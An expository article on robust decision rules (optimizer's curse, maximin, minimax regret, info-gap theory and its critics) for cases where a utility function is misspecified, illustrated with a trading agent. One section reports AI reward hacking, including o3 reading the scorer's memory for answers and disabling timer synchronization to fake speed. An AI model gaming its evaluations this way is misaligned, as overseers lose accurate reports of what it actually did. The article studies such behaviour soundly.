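# Decision rules that trade expected value for robustness to a misspecified objective

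## The problem and the basic decision rules

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard rule is expected utility maximization. The agent starts with a set of options, a probability for each state the world might be in, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. For each option, the agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and it chooses the option with the highest average. An agent that follows this rule is called a maximizer.

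A maximizer does what its utility function implies even where the function is wrong. Somebody has to write the function down or train a computer to learn it from examples, and either way it will probably omit things that people care about. The *true utility* measures what the designers want, and the agent cannot observe it. The *proxy* is the utility or reward function that the designers give the agent, and it only approximates the true utility. Some differences between the two are harmless. For example, if the proxy is exactly double the true utility everywhere, the agent makes the same choices as it would with the true utility. Problems arise when the proxy is a *misspecified objective*, meaning that it ranks some options differently from the true utility.

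Statisticians, engineers, economists and AI researchers have proposed rules that accept a lower expected utility in exchange for protection against error. Most of these rules were originally designed to handle uncertainty about the world. Whether they also protect against a wrong utility function depends on the rule.

### Four plans for a trading agent

The following small example, for comparing the rules, follows a case in *New paper*, an announcement of Jessica Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A maximizer must make money on the stock market, and its utility function does not account for whether it causes a crash.

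Suppose a trading agent can choose one of four plans, A, B, C or X. The proxy is profit, and the plans score 2, 4, 6 and 20. The first three are ordinary strategies for which only profit matters, so their true utilities are also 2, 4 and 6. Plan X makes its money through a manoeuvre that crashes the market, and its true utility is -100. The maximizer chooses X and gets a true utility of -100, when it could have had 6 from plan C.

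The agent's forecast in this example is correct, since Plan X does earn 20. A better model of the market would only make the agent more confident in the plan.

### Three things that can be wrong

Written out in full, the quantity that a maximizer computes for an option $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, U(f(a, s, \theta)).$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world and $p(s)$ is its probability. The function $f$ is the agent's model of what happens if it does $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the set of fixed numbers in that model. $U$ is the utility of the result. Errors can enter in three places.

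The agent may have a *parameter* wrong. For example, if it assumes the broker's fee is 1 when the fee is 3, it overrates every plan that trades often. It may have the *probability distribution* wrong, for instance by using a few calm years to put the chance of a falling market at 5% when the chance is closer to 20%. Or it may have the *utility function* wrong, for instance by using a profit function that has no term for a crash.

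The first two are errors about the world, so observations can reveal them. The broker's statement may show a different balance than the agent expected, or the market may fall more often than predicted. If the error is in $U$, the agent finds the 20 it expected in its account after the crash and has no reason to revise anything. Only someone who knows something about the true utility can see that the plan went badly.

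This also limits how much caution about the first two errors can help. If X earns 20 in every state, an agent that distrusts its probabilities but trusts its utility function will still choose X, however many alternative probabilities it considers. An agent can instead spread its belief over several candidate utility functions and average them, but this is still ordinary expected utility with more unknowns. It helps only if at least one candidate includes the crash.

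### Why maximizing makes errors worse

A maximizer tends to choose options whose scores are too high, because an option can score highest either by being good or by having a large positive error in its score. If the agent picked at random instead, the errors would roughly cancel, since some options look better than they are and others look worse.

For example, suppose an agent picks the higher-scoring of two options, each with a true value of exactly 0. Each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, so it is right on average. The two errors are independent, so at least one score is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations. The top score is -1 in the fourth, which makes its average +0.5. The agent therefore expects, on average, 0.5 more than it will get, although neither score is biased.

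Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated the expected disappointment for options with equal true values whose scores have independent, normally distributed noise. Ben-Haim (2019) reprints their results in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations of the noise with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

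The effect is largest when the options' true values are equal. It shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because the agent will usually pick that option, and an unbiased score for it is right on average. But the effect shrinks slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, fixed a faulty simulation that had made it seem to shrink much faster. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates by 0.21.

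The general proof takes one line. Write $S$ for scores and $T$ for true utilities, let $k$ be the option with the highest score and let $m$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$S_k - T_k \;\ge\; S_k - T_m \;\ge\; S_m - T_m.$$

The first step holds because $T_m \ge T_k$, and the second because $S_k \ge S_m$. If the score of the truly best option is correct on average, the rightmost expression averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

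Smith and Winkler assume that every score is unbiased, but the proof uses that assumption only for $m$. The scores of all the other options can be biased by any amount, so the argument also applies to misspecified objectives, where the errors are nonrandom omissions. In the four-plan example, $m$ is C, whose score is correct, and the chain of inequalities is 120 ≥ 14 ≥ 0.

Errors do more damage when some options are scored less reliably than others. For example, an agent might choose among a hundred options that are all truly worth 0. Ninety-nine of the scores are off by 1 and the last is off by 3, with each error equally likely to be positive or negative. The agent picks the last option whenever its error is positive, which is half the time. Maximizing the score therefore disproportionately selects options whose scores are least reliable. Errors shared by all the options matter much less.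 If the proxy overrates every option by 5 units, the ranking does not change, and Smith and Winkler make the related point that positive correlation between the errors reduces the disappointment.

None of this necessarily makes the *decision* bad. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post by a co-author of a parallel 2007 paper, says the curse is in the estimate, which is too optimistic about the value of choosing well. When all the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but has lost nothing. It loses something when the true values differ and the errors are large enough to reverse their order, as with X.

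Smith and Winkler's remedy stays within expected utility theory. The agent treats each score as noisy evidence, combines it with a prior belief about how good such options tend to be, and maximizes the corrected score. Scores with large errors shrink towards the prior, and the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim, who founded a rival approach, asks in reply where the probability distributions would come from. The question seems fair for errors in a parameter and harder to answer for a utility function, because the designers would need a distribution over the things they forgot.

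### A high score without the work

AI systems now provide real examples of this, usually called *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its measured score in a way that does not accomplish the task.

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, describes a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring code compared the output with a known correct answer and timed the run. The program o3 submitted searched the scoring code's memory for the already computed answer, returned it, and switched off the synchronization that the timer relied on. It produced correct output and appeared to run almost infinitely fast, without doing any of the computation. When METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no"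 ten times out of ten, so it could tell the proxy from the goal, at least when asked.

METR notes that its test scores were not the reward o3 received in training, and it interprets the behaviour as a habit that the model learned in training and carried over to the tests. A language model may not be a maximizer in the textbook sense. The training process is closer to one, because it searches over a huge number of possible behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well.

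The gap between score and achievement can be large. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards neither number as a robust measurement, and this uncertainty is itself a drawback of a proxy that the model can exploit.

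Some evidence also suggests that harder optimization widens the gap, as the curse would imply. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into small grid games that record both the reward the agent observes and a hidden measure of what the game's designers wanted. In a tomato-watering game, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. The prompts did not state the goal, however, which weakens this result. In a different game, telling one model the goal raised its hidden score from -9.06 to 21.96. Their training experiments are more direct evidence, because the difference between the two scores grew when they trained smaller models on the observed reward.

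A comparison of two related models gives similar evidence. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training, and calls the difference suggestive. The comparison covers only one model family. Two Claude models in the same benchmark had a rate of zero, so training a capable system does not automatically produce this behaviour.

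### Deciding without probabilities

Smith and Winkler's remedy needs a prior. Decision makers face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results. They may still be able to say what is possible. They then write down an *uncertainty set* of every model, distribution or utility function they want to guard against, without assigning weights to its members.

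The oldest rule for this situation is *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950. Let $v(a, s)$ be the value of option $a$ if $s$ is the true member of the uncertainty set $\mathcal{S}$. The agent solves

$$\max_a \; \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; v(a, s).$$

The maximin rule finds each option's worst outcome over the set and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. This is like a game in which the agent moves first and an opponent, having seen the move, picks the most damaging $s$.

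Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, *minimax regret*. The regret of an option is its shortfall from whatever would have been best in hindsight, and the agent makes the largest regret as small as it can:

$$\min_a \; \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \Big[ \max_b v(b, s) - v(a, s) \Big].$$

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. Suppose cash pays 1 whatever happens, while shares pay 10 in a rising market and 0 in a falling one. Under maximin the agent holds cash, because its worst payoff is 1 and the worst payoff from shares is 0. Under minimax regret the agent buys shares, because holding cash could leave it 9 short of the best choice, while holding shares could leave it only 1 short. The maximin agent gives up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 1, and would do so even if the market almost never fell. Minimax regret is the more optimistic rule because it counts a missed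 gain as a loss, and that optimism can be dangerous when the proxy is misspecified.

### Maximin on the four plans

To apply these rules to the trading agent, the designers need an uncertainty set for the true utilities. In a simple one, each plan has an *error weight* $w$, which reflects how far they think the profit score could be from the truth for that kind of plan, and a single number $h$ sets the overall level of error for all plans. The true utility of each plan then lies within $h \times w$ of its score, so the worst case is the score minus $h \times w$. The weights are 0.5, 1, 2 and 20. Plan X has a weight of 20 because it moves the whole market and the designers have little idea what else it does.

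| Plan | Score (proxy) | True utility | Reference frequency | Error weight | Worst case, h = 1 | Worst case, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0.19 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| X | 20 | -100 | 0.01 | 20 | 0 | -40 |

The reference frequency is how often trusted human traders choose each plan. Rules that keep an agent close to familiar behaviour use this frequency, but maximin does not.

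At $h = 0$ the agent is a plain maximizer and chooses X. As $h$ increases, it switches to C at about 0.78, to B at 2, and to A at 4. For example, the best worst case is 4 at $h = 1$, where the agent chooses C, and 1 at $h = 3$, where it chooses B.

This rule and every other one can be judged by what it guarantees, under which assumption, and how much expected value it gives up. Maximin at $h = 1$ guarantees a true utility of at least 4 if the error model holds at $h = 1$. Strictly, the model only has to hold for C, the plan the agent carries out. The rule gives up 14 units of profit, the difference between 20 and 6, which would have been a real loss had X been harmless.

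The error model does *not* hold at $h = 1$, because the score of X is wrong by 120, which requires $h = 6$. If the designers widen the set until it contains the truth, the worst cases become -1, -2, -6 and -100. The agent then chooses A, which guarantees at least -1 and has a true utility of 2. The smaller set gave a better result even though it excluded the truth, because it was wrong only about X, which the agent was going to avoid anyway.

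The Bayesian correction does about as well here if someone supplies the prior. If the error weights are standard deviations of normal noise, and the true utilities of such plans average 3 with a standard deviation of 3, the corrected scores are about 2.0, 3.9, 5.1 and 3.4. An agent that maximizes these scores also picks C.

Both methods depend on the 20 in the last row of the error weights. If the designers had given all four plans the same weight, maximin would subtract the same amount from every score, leave the order unchanged, and choose X at every value of $h$. The protection came from the designers' suspicion that profit was a poor guide to plans like X, which they had to have before the agent chose.

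## Info-gap theory: how much error a decision can tolerate

Maximin requires a value for $h$, the overall level of error, and the trading agent's designers had no good way to choose one. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed info-gap theory for people in this position. They may have no idea how wrong their estimates are, but they often know what result they need. For each option, they work out how wrong the estimates could be before the option fails to deliver that result, and they choose the option that tolerates the most error. Ben-Haim calls this *robust satisficing*. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on a result that is good enough.

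In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) defines an info-gap as the difference between what someone knows and what they need to know to make a reliable decision. The theory began in engineering, and he lists later uses in conservation, forest management, port security and monetary policy.

### The parts of an info-gap analysis

An info-gap analysis needs a system model, a model of the uncertainty and a performance requirement. The system model gives the value $v(a, s)$ of option $a$ when $s$ is the truth about whatever the designers are unsure of. The unknown $s$ could be a number such as a growth rate, a curve, a probability distribution or a utility function.

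The uncertainty model starts from a best estimate $\tilde s$ and surrounds it with uncertainty sets $\mathcal{S}(h)$, one for each $h \ge 0$. The sets must satisfy

$$\mathcal{S}(0) = \{\tilde s\}, \qquad \mathcal{S}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{S}(h') \ \text{ whenever } h < h'.$$

At $h = 0$ the set contains only the estimate. As $h$ grows, the sets take in more possibilities and never lose any. There is usually no largest set, and therefore no worst case. The sets also assign no probabilities to the possibilities in them. Ben-Haim (2010) warns against reading a uniform distribution into them, because that is already a definite statement about likelihood. He accepts that a different estimate usually changes the choice. Critics have called the theory local, and a form of maximin.

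The performance requirement $r$ is the lowest value the designers can accept. The *robustness* of an option is the largest error at which the option still meets it:

$$\hat h(a, r) = \max \Big\{ h \ge 0 : \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}(h)} v(a, s) \ge r \Big\}.$$

To compute an option's robustness, the designers pick a small $h$, find the option's worst value over the set for that $h$, and compare it with $r$. If the option passes, they raise $h$ and try again until it fails. An option that fails even at $h = 0$ has a robustness of zero.

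Errors can also turn out well. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, pairs robustness with a second function, now called *opportuneness*, for a windfall $r_w$ that is much better than the requirement:

$$\hat \beta(a, r_w) = \min \Big\{ h \ge 0 : \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}(h)} v(a, s) \ge r_w \Big\}.$$

Opportuneness is the smallest error that makes the windfall possible, so a lower value is better. Robustness and opportuneness can rank options differently. Ben-Haim expects most people to choose by robustness and use opportuneness for fine-tuning.

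### Two basic results

Robustness falls, or at best stays level, as the requirement rises. Suppose $r'$ is a stricter requirement than $r$. Any $h$ at which the option's worst value is at least $r'$ is also one at which it is at least $r$. The errors that the option can tolerate under $r'$ are therefore a subset of those it can tolerate under $r$, and

$$\hat h(a, r') \le \hat h(a, r) \quad \text{for } r' > r.$$

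The other result concerns an option's predicted value, $v(a, \tilde s)$. If the designers require exactly this value, the option passes at $h = 0$, because the estimate is then the only possibility. As soon as $h$ is positive, the set contains something slightly worse, and the option fails. Its robustness is therefore zero:

$$\hat h\big(a, v(a, \tilde s)\big) = 0.$$

The proof assumes that more uncertainty always allows a worse outcome, a condition Ben-Haim states in a footnote in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011).

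Ben-Haim concludes from this that predicted outcomes are a poor basis for choosing between designs. The result alone does not justify so strong a conclusion, because it applies to every option, including the cautious ones. The predicted 2 from plan A is exactly as fragile as the predicted 20 from plan X. Options differ in how fast robustness increases as the designers require less than the predicted outcome.

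### The four plans

In the four-plan example, a plan with error weight $w$ meets the requirement as long as its worst case, $\text{score} - h w$, is at least $r$. Its robustness is therefore

$$\hat h = \frac{\text{score} - r}{w},$$

or zero if the score is below $r$. The numerator is the plan's margin over the requirement, and the weight converts that margin into a tolerance for error. Ben-Haim derives the same formula for linear economic models.

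| Requirement | A | B | C | X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | A or B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.95 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | B or C |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.85 | C |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | X |

If the designers need a true utility of at least 3, the agent picks C, which meets that requirement as long as its score is no more than 3 units too high, or 1.5 times its weight. C's score is exact, so the agent gets 6. The agent gives up 14 units of profit, as it does under maximin at $h = 1$, but the info-gap rule doesn't require anyone to specify how large the errors might be.

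With a requirement of 1, the agent picks B and gets a true utility of 4, which is 2 less than C would have given. In this case, the agent didn't need B's tolerance for error.

With a requirement of 5, the agent picks X and crashes the market. At that level, plan C has a margin of 1 unit and X has a margin of 15, an advantage that even a weight of 20 does not cancel. The agent switches to X at a requirement of about 4.4. Robust satisficing is therefore not always cautious, because it makes the same choice as the maximizer when designers set the requirement too high.

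This is the right answer for some decision makers. If a firm goes bankrupt when it earns less than 5, a plan that reliably earns 4 is useless to it, so it may as well gamble. But by that reasoning, a true utility of -100 is no worse than a true utility of 4. The designers of the trading agent would do better to set the requirement at the level where real harm begins.

Opportuneness is a worse criterion here. Suppose the windfall is 30. Plan C would need an error level of 12 to reach it, while X would need only 0.5, because X's large error weight allows large errors in both directions. An agent that chose by opportuneness would favor X, the plan whose score the designers trust least.

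### Crossing curves

On a graph of robustness against the requirement, each plan is a straight line. The line reaches zero at the plan's score and rises as the requirement falls, steeply for a plan with a small weight and gently for one with a large weight. The lines for B and C cross at a requirement of 2, where both plans tolerate an error level of 2. For any two plans $i$ and $j$ with scores $S$ and weights $w$, the robustness at the crossing is

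$$h_\times = \frac{S_i - S_j}{w_i - w_j}.$$

This is positive only if the plan with the higher score also has the larger weight. Ben-Haim proves this condition for linear models in general. If the higher-scoring plan had the smaller weight, it would be more robust at every requirement it could meet, so there would be no trade-off between score and robustness. For C and X the formula gives about 0.78, the error level at which maximin switched from X to C.

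An *innovation dilemma* is Ben-Haim's term for a choice between a promising but unfamiliar option and a less promising but better understood one. *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) gives an engineering example. A hole in a loaded plate concentrates stress at its edge, and irregularities in the hole's shape affect how much. The designer can leave the hole as drilled or polish it. A drilled hole should be a perfect circle, but it may have fine, unpredictable blemishes. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round.

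His models predict a stress concentration factor of 2.0 for the unpolished hole and 2.9 for the polished one. Lower is better, so a designer who trusts the models will skip the polishing. But as the designer raises the limit on this factor, the unpolished hole gains robustness more slowly, and the two robustness curves cross at 3.3. If the part can withstand a higher factor than that, the polished hole meets the limit under larger errors in shape, and the designer should polish.

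Ben-Haim's calculation treats the relative sizes of the possible irregularities as known, and only their overall scale $h$ as unknown. He allows larger irregularities, and much finer ones, for the unpolished hole. These relative sizes correspond to the error weights in the trading example, and without them the curves would not cross where they do.

### A contaminated aquifer

Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, applied the theory to a scenario that represents a real contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A chemical has spilled onto soil above an aquifer that supplies a town with water. Removing the chemical is expensive and exposes workers to it, so the managers must decide what fraction to remove.

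The system model is an equation for how the chemical spreads and decays in groundwater, and it predicts the concentration at a checkpoint 20 metres away. The main unknown is $I(t)$, the rate at which the chemical enters the aquifer over time, which depends on future rain and snowmelt. The best estimate $\tilde I(t)$ is a smooth decline. The uncertainty set at level $h$ contains every curve for which

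$$\int \big(I - \tilde I\big)^2 dt \;\le\; h^2 \int \tilde I^{\,2}\, dt.$$

A set can therefore include one large surge or a long series of small ones, as long as the total deviation stays within the bound. The concentration at the checkpoint must never exceed the regulatory limit.

If the managers remove less than about 4% of the chemical, the robustness is zero, because the water would exceed the limit even if the best estimate were correct. Removing 6% keeps the water within the limit only if the estimate is off by less than 1%. Removing 50% raises the tolerable error to about 39%.

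Harp and Vesselinov also computed opportuneness for a stricter health goal that the managers would like to meet but do not have to. With 6% removed, the inflow would have to differ from the estimate by at least 56% before the stricter goal became possible. With 50% removed, it would have to differ by at least 39%, and with about 76% or more removed, the goal is met under the best estimate. In this case, removing more improves both robustness and opportuneness.

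More removal always increases both robustness and cost, and the analysis does not determine what percentage to remove. Somebody has to judge how much is enough, and a tolerance of 39% means little without some sense of how wrong such estimates tend to be. The analysis also covers only one source of error. Harp and Vesselinov treated the speed of the groundwater as known, so the 39% does not apply to errors in that speed.

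Others have also traded performance for tolerance of error. Akram, Ben-Haim and Eitrheim (2007), in *Robust-satisficing monetary policy under parameter uncertainty*, derived policies for a central bank that is unsure of the parameter values in its model of the economy. In machine learning, *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes a rule that picks the action that reaches a threshold under the widest range of adversarial interference. A later target-based rule is also called robust satisficing but uses a different formula.

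In the aquifer case, the managers are uncertain about their model of the world but not about the goal, because the law sets the limit.

### When more robustness means a better chance of success

Someone who needs a true utility of 3 presumably cares about the probability of getting it, and the more robust plan can have the lower probability. At a requirement of 3, plan C tolerates more error than plan B. But suppose C's score is 4 too high nine times in ten and B's is always exact. Then C misses the requirement nine times in ten and B never does. The robustness figures stay the same, because they don't depend on how often each error occurs.

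Ben-Haim has proved several theorems about when the two do agree. He calls them proxy theorems, because robustness stands in for an unknown probability. (This use of "proxy" has nothing to do with proxy utility functions.)

The simplest of them applies when success depends on a single uncertain number, when a higher value of that number is always better or always worse, and when the option chosen affects neither the uncertainty sets nor the probability distribution. Ben-Haim gives the example of a foraging animal with one unit of time left before nightfall. Its present site yields energy at a rate of exactly 1, and another site should yield 1.1, with an estimated error of 0.1 that may itself be wrong. The animal can move after 0.1 of the time or after 0.4. Moving earlier gives the higher predicted total, 1.09 against 1.06.

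Suppose the animal needs 0.9 to survive the night. If it moves early, it survives only if the new site yields at least 0.89. If it moves late, a yield of 0.83 is enough. The late move is more robust, with a tolerance of about 2.7, compared with 2.1 for the early move. It is also at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution, because any yield of at least 0.89 is also above 0.83. If the animal needs more than 1, both rankings reverse and it should move early.

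The general proof follows the same pattern. Each option has a threshold that the uncertain number must not cross. A looser threshold allows a larger error and makes the number less likely to cross it.

The trading plans do not meet this condition, because each plan's score has its own error. Ben-Haim has another theorem that could cover them. Write the true utility of a plan as

$$T = \text{score} + w\,\zeta,$$

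where $\zeta$ is a random error. The plan meets the requirement when $\zeta \ge -\hat h$. If $\zeta$ has the same distribution for every plan, then the plan with the largest $\hat h$ also has the highest probability of success. The designers do not need to know what that distribution looks like.

They do need the right weights, which is a demanding condition because it implies that errors in the score of X follow the same pattern as errors in the score of A but are forty times as large. Ben-Haim says that the theorem depends critically on this assumption. The theorem also works only for one-sided requirements. If a central bank wants inflation to stay inside a band, a policy that moves inflation away from the upper limit moves it towards the lower one, and robustness often stops tracking the probability of success.

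Ben-Haim's *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness and probability to agree. The main condition, which he calls coherence, is roughly that when changing the option shifts the probabilities, the uncertainty sets shift to match. He accepts that many distributions do not meet it. Even where a theorem applies, the decision maker learns only that the chance of success is as high as the options allow, which may still be very small.

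Ben-Haim argues that selection can lead animals or firms to use sets that match a distribution they do not know. Those whose sets happen to match will meet their requirements more often, so they survive. Trial and error can therefore produce the match without anyone understanding it.

### When the utility function is wrong

This kind of selection requires observable failures, such as a forager going hungry after misjudging a site. The trading agent detects no failure after a crash. The designers therefore have to set the weights, because an agent that learns from profit will conclude that the score of X was accurate and the weight of 20 was far too high.

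At a requirement of 3, plan C has a robustness of 1.5 and plan X has a robustness of $17/w$, so the agent chooses X if X's weight $w$ is below about 11.3. To prevent this, the designers must judge X's score to be at least 5.7 times less reliable than C's. If they judge it to be only five times less reliable, X has the highest calculated robustness of the available plans, and the agent chooses it and crashes the market.

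A lower requirement makes this easier, because the threshold falls to about 6.3 at a requirement of 1 and to 5 at a requirement of 0. The threshold rises to 16 at a requirement of 4.

More worryingly, the threshold also depends on how high the bad plan scores. If X earned 200 instead of 20, its weight would have to exceed about 131 for the agent to choose C at a requirement of 3. Each increase in the score requires a proportionate increase in the weight. An agent that searches more widely will tend to find plans with more extreme scores, so fixed weights that are adequate for a weak optimizer may fail for a strong one.

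As with maximin, the rule gives no protection if every plan has the same weight, because the plan with the highest score then has the largest margin and tolerates the most error. In the trading example, this is X for every requirement below 20. Designers who think their utility function could be wrong by any amount, and do not know where, would still choose the same plan as a maximizer if they followed this rule.

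This case arises in Ben-Haim's own work. His paper on probability of success includes an employer who offers a worker a contract that pays different amounts in different circumstances. The employer is unsure how the worker values the pay, and wants the worker's expected utility to be high enough for the worker to accept. In the uncertainty model, the worker's true utility $u_i$ in each circumstance $i$ can differ from the estimate $\tilde u_i$ by up to $h$, with the same $h$ for every circumstance and every contract. Because the probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1, the worst case is

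$$\sum_i p_i\,(\tilde u_i - h) = \sum_i p_i\,\tilde u_i - h.$$

Every contract loses exactly $h$, so if the employer doubted only the utility function, the most robust contract would be the one with the highest estimated utility, which the employer would also choose with no doubt at all. Ben-Haim's employer is also unsure of the probabilities, and errors in those can affect some contracts more than others.

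Like maximin, info-gap robustness therefore protects against a misspecified objective only where the designers already know which scores are unreliable. This requires less knowledge than repairing the utility function would. A strong enough general suspicion of plans that move the whole market would suffice, even if the designers did not foresee the crash or quantify its harm. Such knowledge is often available in the fields where the theory was developed. In Ben-Haim's example of an investment portfolio, the weights come from information about how much each asset's value tends to vary, and an engineer can examine drilled holes. But there may be no such record for a consideration that the designers forgot to include in the utility function.

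## Objections to info-gap theory and the replies

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has published dozens of criticisms of info-gap theory, most of which come down to two charges. The first is that the theory is a version of Wald's maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. The second is that it examines only the neighbourhood of a single estimate, although Ben-Haim recommends it for cases where the estimate may be far from the truth. The second charge matters more to someone choosing a rule, because a rule doesn't have to be new to be the right one.

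### Robustness as a maximin problem

In ordinary maximin, the agent chooses an option and an opponent then picks the most damaging state. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, lets the agent choose an error level $h$ along with the option $a$. The opponent may then pick any $s$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{S}(h)$. The agent's payoff is no longer the utility of the result. It is

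$$g(a, h, s) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } v(a, s) \ge r, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A larger $h$ pays more, but it also gives the opponent more to choose from. If the set contains even one $s$ for which the option misses the requirement $r$, the opponent picks it and the agent gets nothing. The best $h$ for an option is therefore the largest one at which no such $s$ exists, which is the option's robustness. Maximizing over options as well gives

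$$\max_{a,\; h \ge 0} \; \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}(h)} \; g(a, h, s) \;=\; \max_a \; \hat h(a, r).$$

In the four-plan example with a requirement of 3, the agent could choose plan C and an error level of 1.5. The opponent can then lower C's true utility to 3 but no further, so the agent gets 1.5. If the agent chooses 1.6 instead, the opponent lowers C's true utility to 2.8 and the agent gets 0. Every other plan gives the agent less than 1.5, so it chooses C, as it did under the info-gap rule.

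Ben-Haim had argued that info-gap cannot be a form of maximin because its uncertainty sets grow without limit and so contain no worst case. Sniedovich's version avoids this difficulty because the agent fixes the horizon of uncertainty $h$ before the opponent moves, so the opponent only has to find the worst member of the set for that $h$.

In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich adds that the robustness function is equivalent to the *radius of stability*, a measure that dates from about 1960. It is the radius of the largest ball, centred on an assumed value of some quantity, in which the system still behaves acceptably. Info-gap robustness is the same measure, with the estimate $\tilde s$ as the centre and "meets the requirement" as the definition of acceptable behaviour. Some users of the theory accept part of this description. Wintle and colleagues wrote in 2011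 that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy", a line Sniedovich quotes in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011).

The algebra is correct, so the theory is not radically new, but this is weaker evidence about whether the theory gives good advice. Sniedovich's general form of maximin allows any payoff function and any set of states, so even expected utility maximization fits it if the opponent has only one state to choose from and the payoff is expected utility. Info-gap is closer to ordinary maximin than that, because the opponent in Sniedovich's version of it has more than one state to choose from. But the agent in this version seeks a large $h$, whereas an ordinary maximin agent seeks a large utility, and the two can act differently.

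### Naming a requirement or naming a worst case

Ben-Haim points out in reply that maximin requires the user to specify a limit on the model's error, while info-gap requires the user to specify an acceptable result. A bank may know the return it owes its depositors without knowing how wrong its model is.

Ben-Haim also argues that info-gap and maximin can disagree even when the analyst knows the size of the error. Suppose the trading agent's designers know that the error level is at most 1, and they need a true utility of 5. Under maximin the agent chooses C, which has a worst case of 4, so no plan can guarantee 5 at this error level. Ben-Haim would instead choose X, the plan that reaches 5 under the widest range of errors. His argument suits a firm that goes bankrupt below 5, but not the designers of the trading agent.

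Sniedovich answers that Ben-Haim has compared info-gap with the wrong instance of maximin. In a 2009 review, he likens Ben-Haim's argument to proving that a kangaroo is not a marsupial by pointing out that it differs from a koala. This is a fair point about classification, but decision-makers choose between particular instances, so Ben-Haim's distinction matters to them. Ben-Haim therefore answers the charge that info-gap adds nothing to ordinary maximin in practice, but not the charge that it belongs to the maximin family.

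Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as a maximin agent with a suitable belief about the size of the error. In the four-plan example, requiring 3 leads to the same choice as maximin at $h = 1.5$, and requiring 1 leads to the same choice as maximin at $h = 3$.

### Testing imported animals for disease

Troffaes and Gosling worked out when this matching holds, without changing the payoff as Sniedovich does. In their example, from *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), border inspectors must decide how many animals to test in a herd of 250. Testing $m$ animals costs $1000(m-1)^2$, destroying the herd after a positive test costs 100,000, and letting a diseased animal through costs 10 million. The inspectors know only that the probability of any given animal being infected is very small. The uncertainty set at level $h$ contains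 every probability from 0 to $h$.

If the inspectors can accept an expected loss of up to 3 million, the info-gap choice is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected loss within that limit for any infection probability up to about 0.15%. If the limit is 500,000, the choice is to test 2 animals, which keeps the expected loss within the limit only for probabilities up to about 0.02%.

The matching rule is *Γ-minimax*. It applies maximin to a set of probability distributions: for each option, the inspectors find the highest expected loss over the set, and they choose the option for which this figure is lowest. Let $L^*(h)$ be that lowest figure at error level $h$. Troffaes and Gosling prove that the info-gap choice with loss limit $L_c$ is the same as the Γ-minimax choice at level $h$ if

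$$L^*(h) = L_c \quad \text{and} \quad L^* \text{ starts to rise immediately above } h.$$

Above $h$, every option's worst loss exceeds the limit, so no option has robustness greater than $h$. An option has robustness $h$ exactly when its worst loss at $h$ is within the limit, and only the Γ-minimax options meet that condition.

Both conditions are necessary for the general result. Suppose that two options have worst losses of 1 and 2 at an error level of 1, and that these jump to 4 and 5 immediately above that level. With a loss limit of 3, both options have a robustness of 1, so the info-gap rule ranks them equally, although the first has a lower worst loss at every error level. Now suppose that one option has a worst loss of zero up to an error level of 1, and another up to a level of 2. Γ-minimax at level 1 ranks them equally, while the info-gap rule selects the second. Troffaes and Gosling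 think any reasonable person would prefer Γ-minimax in the first case and info-gap in the second.

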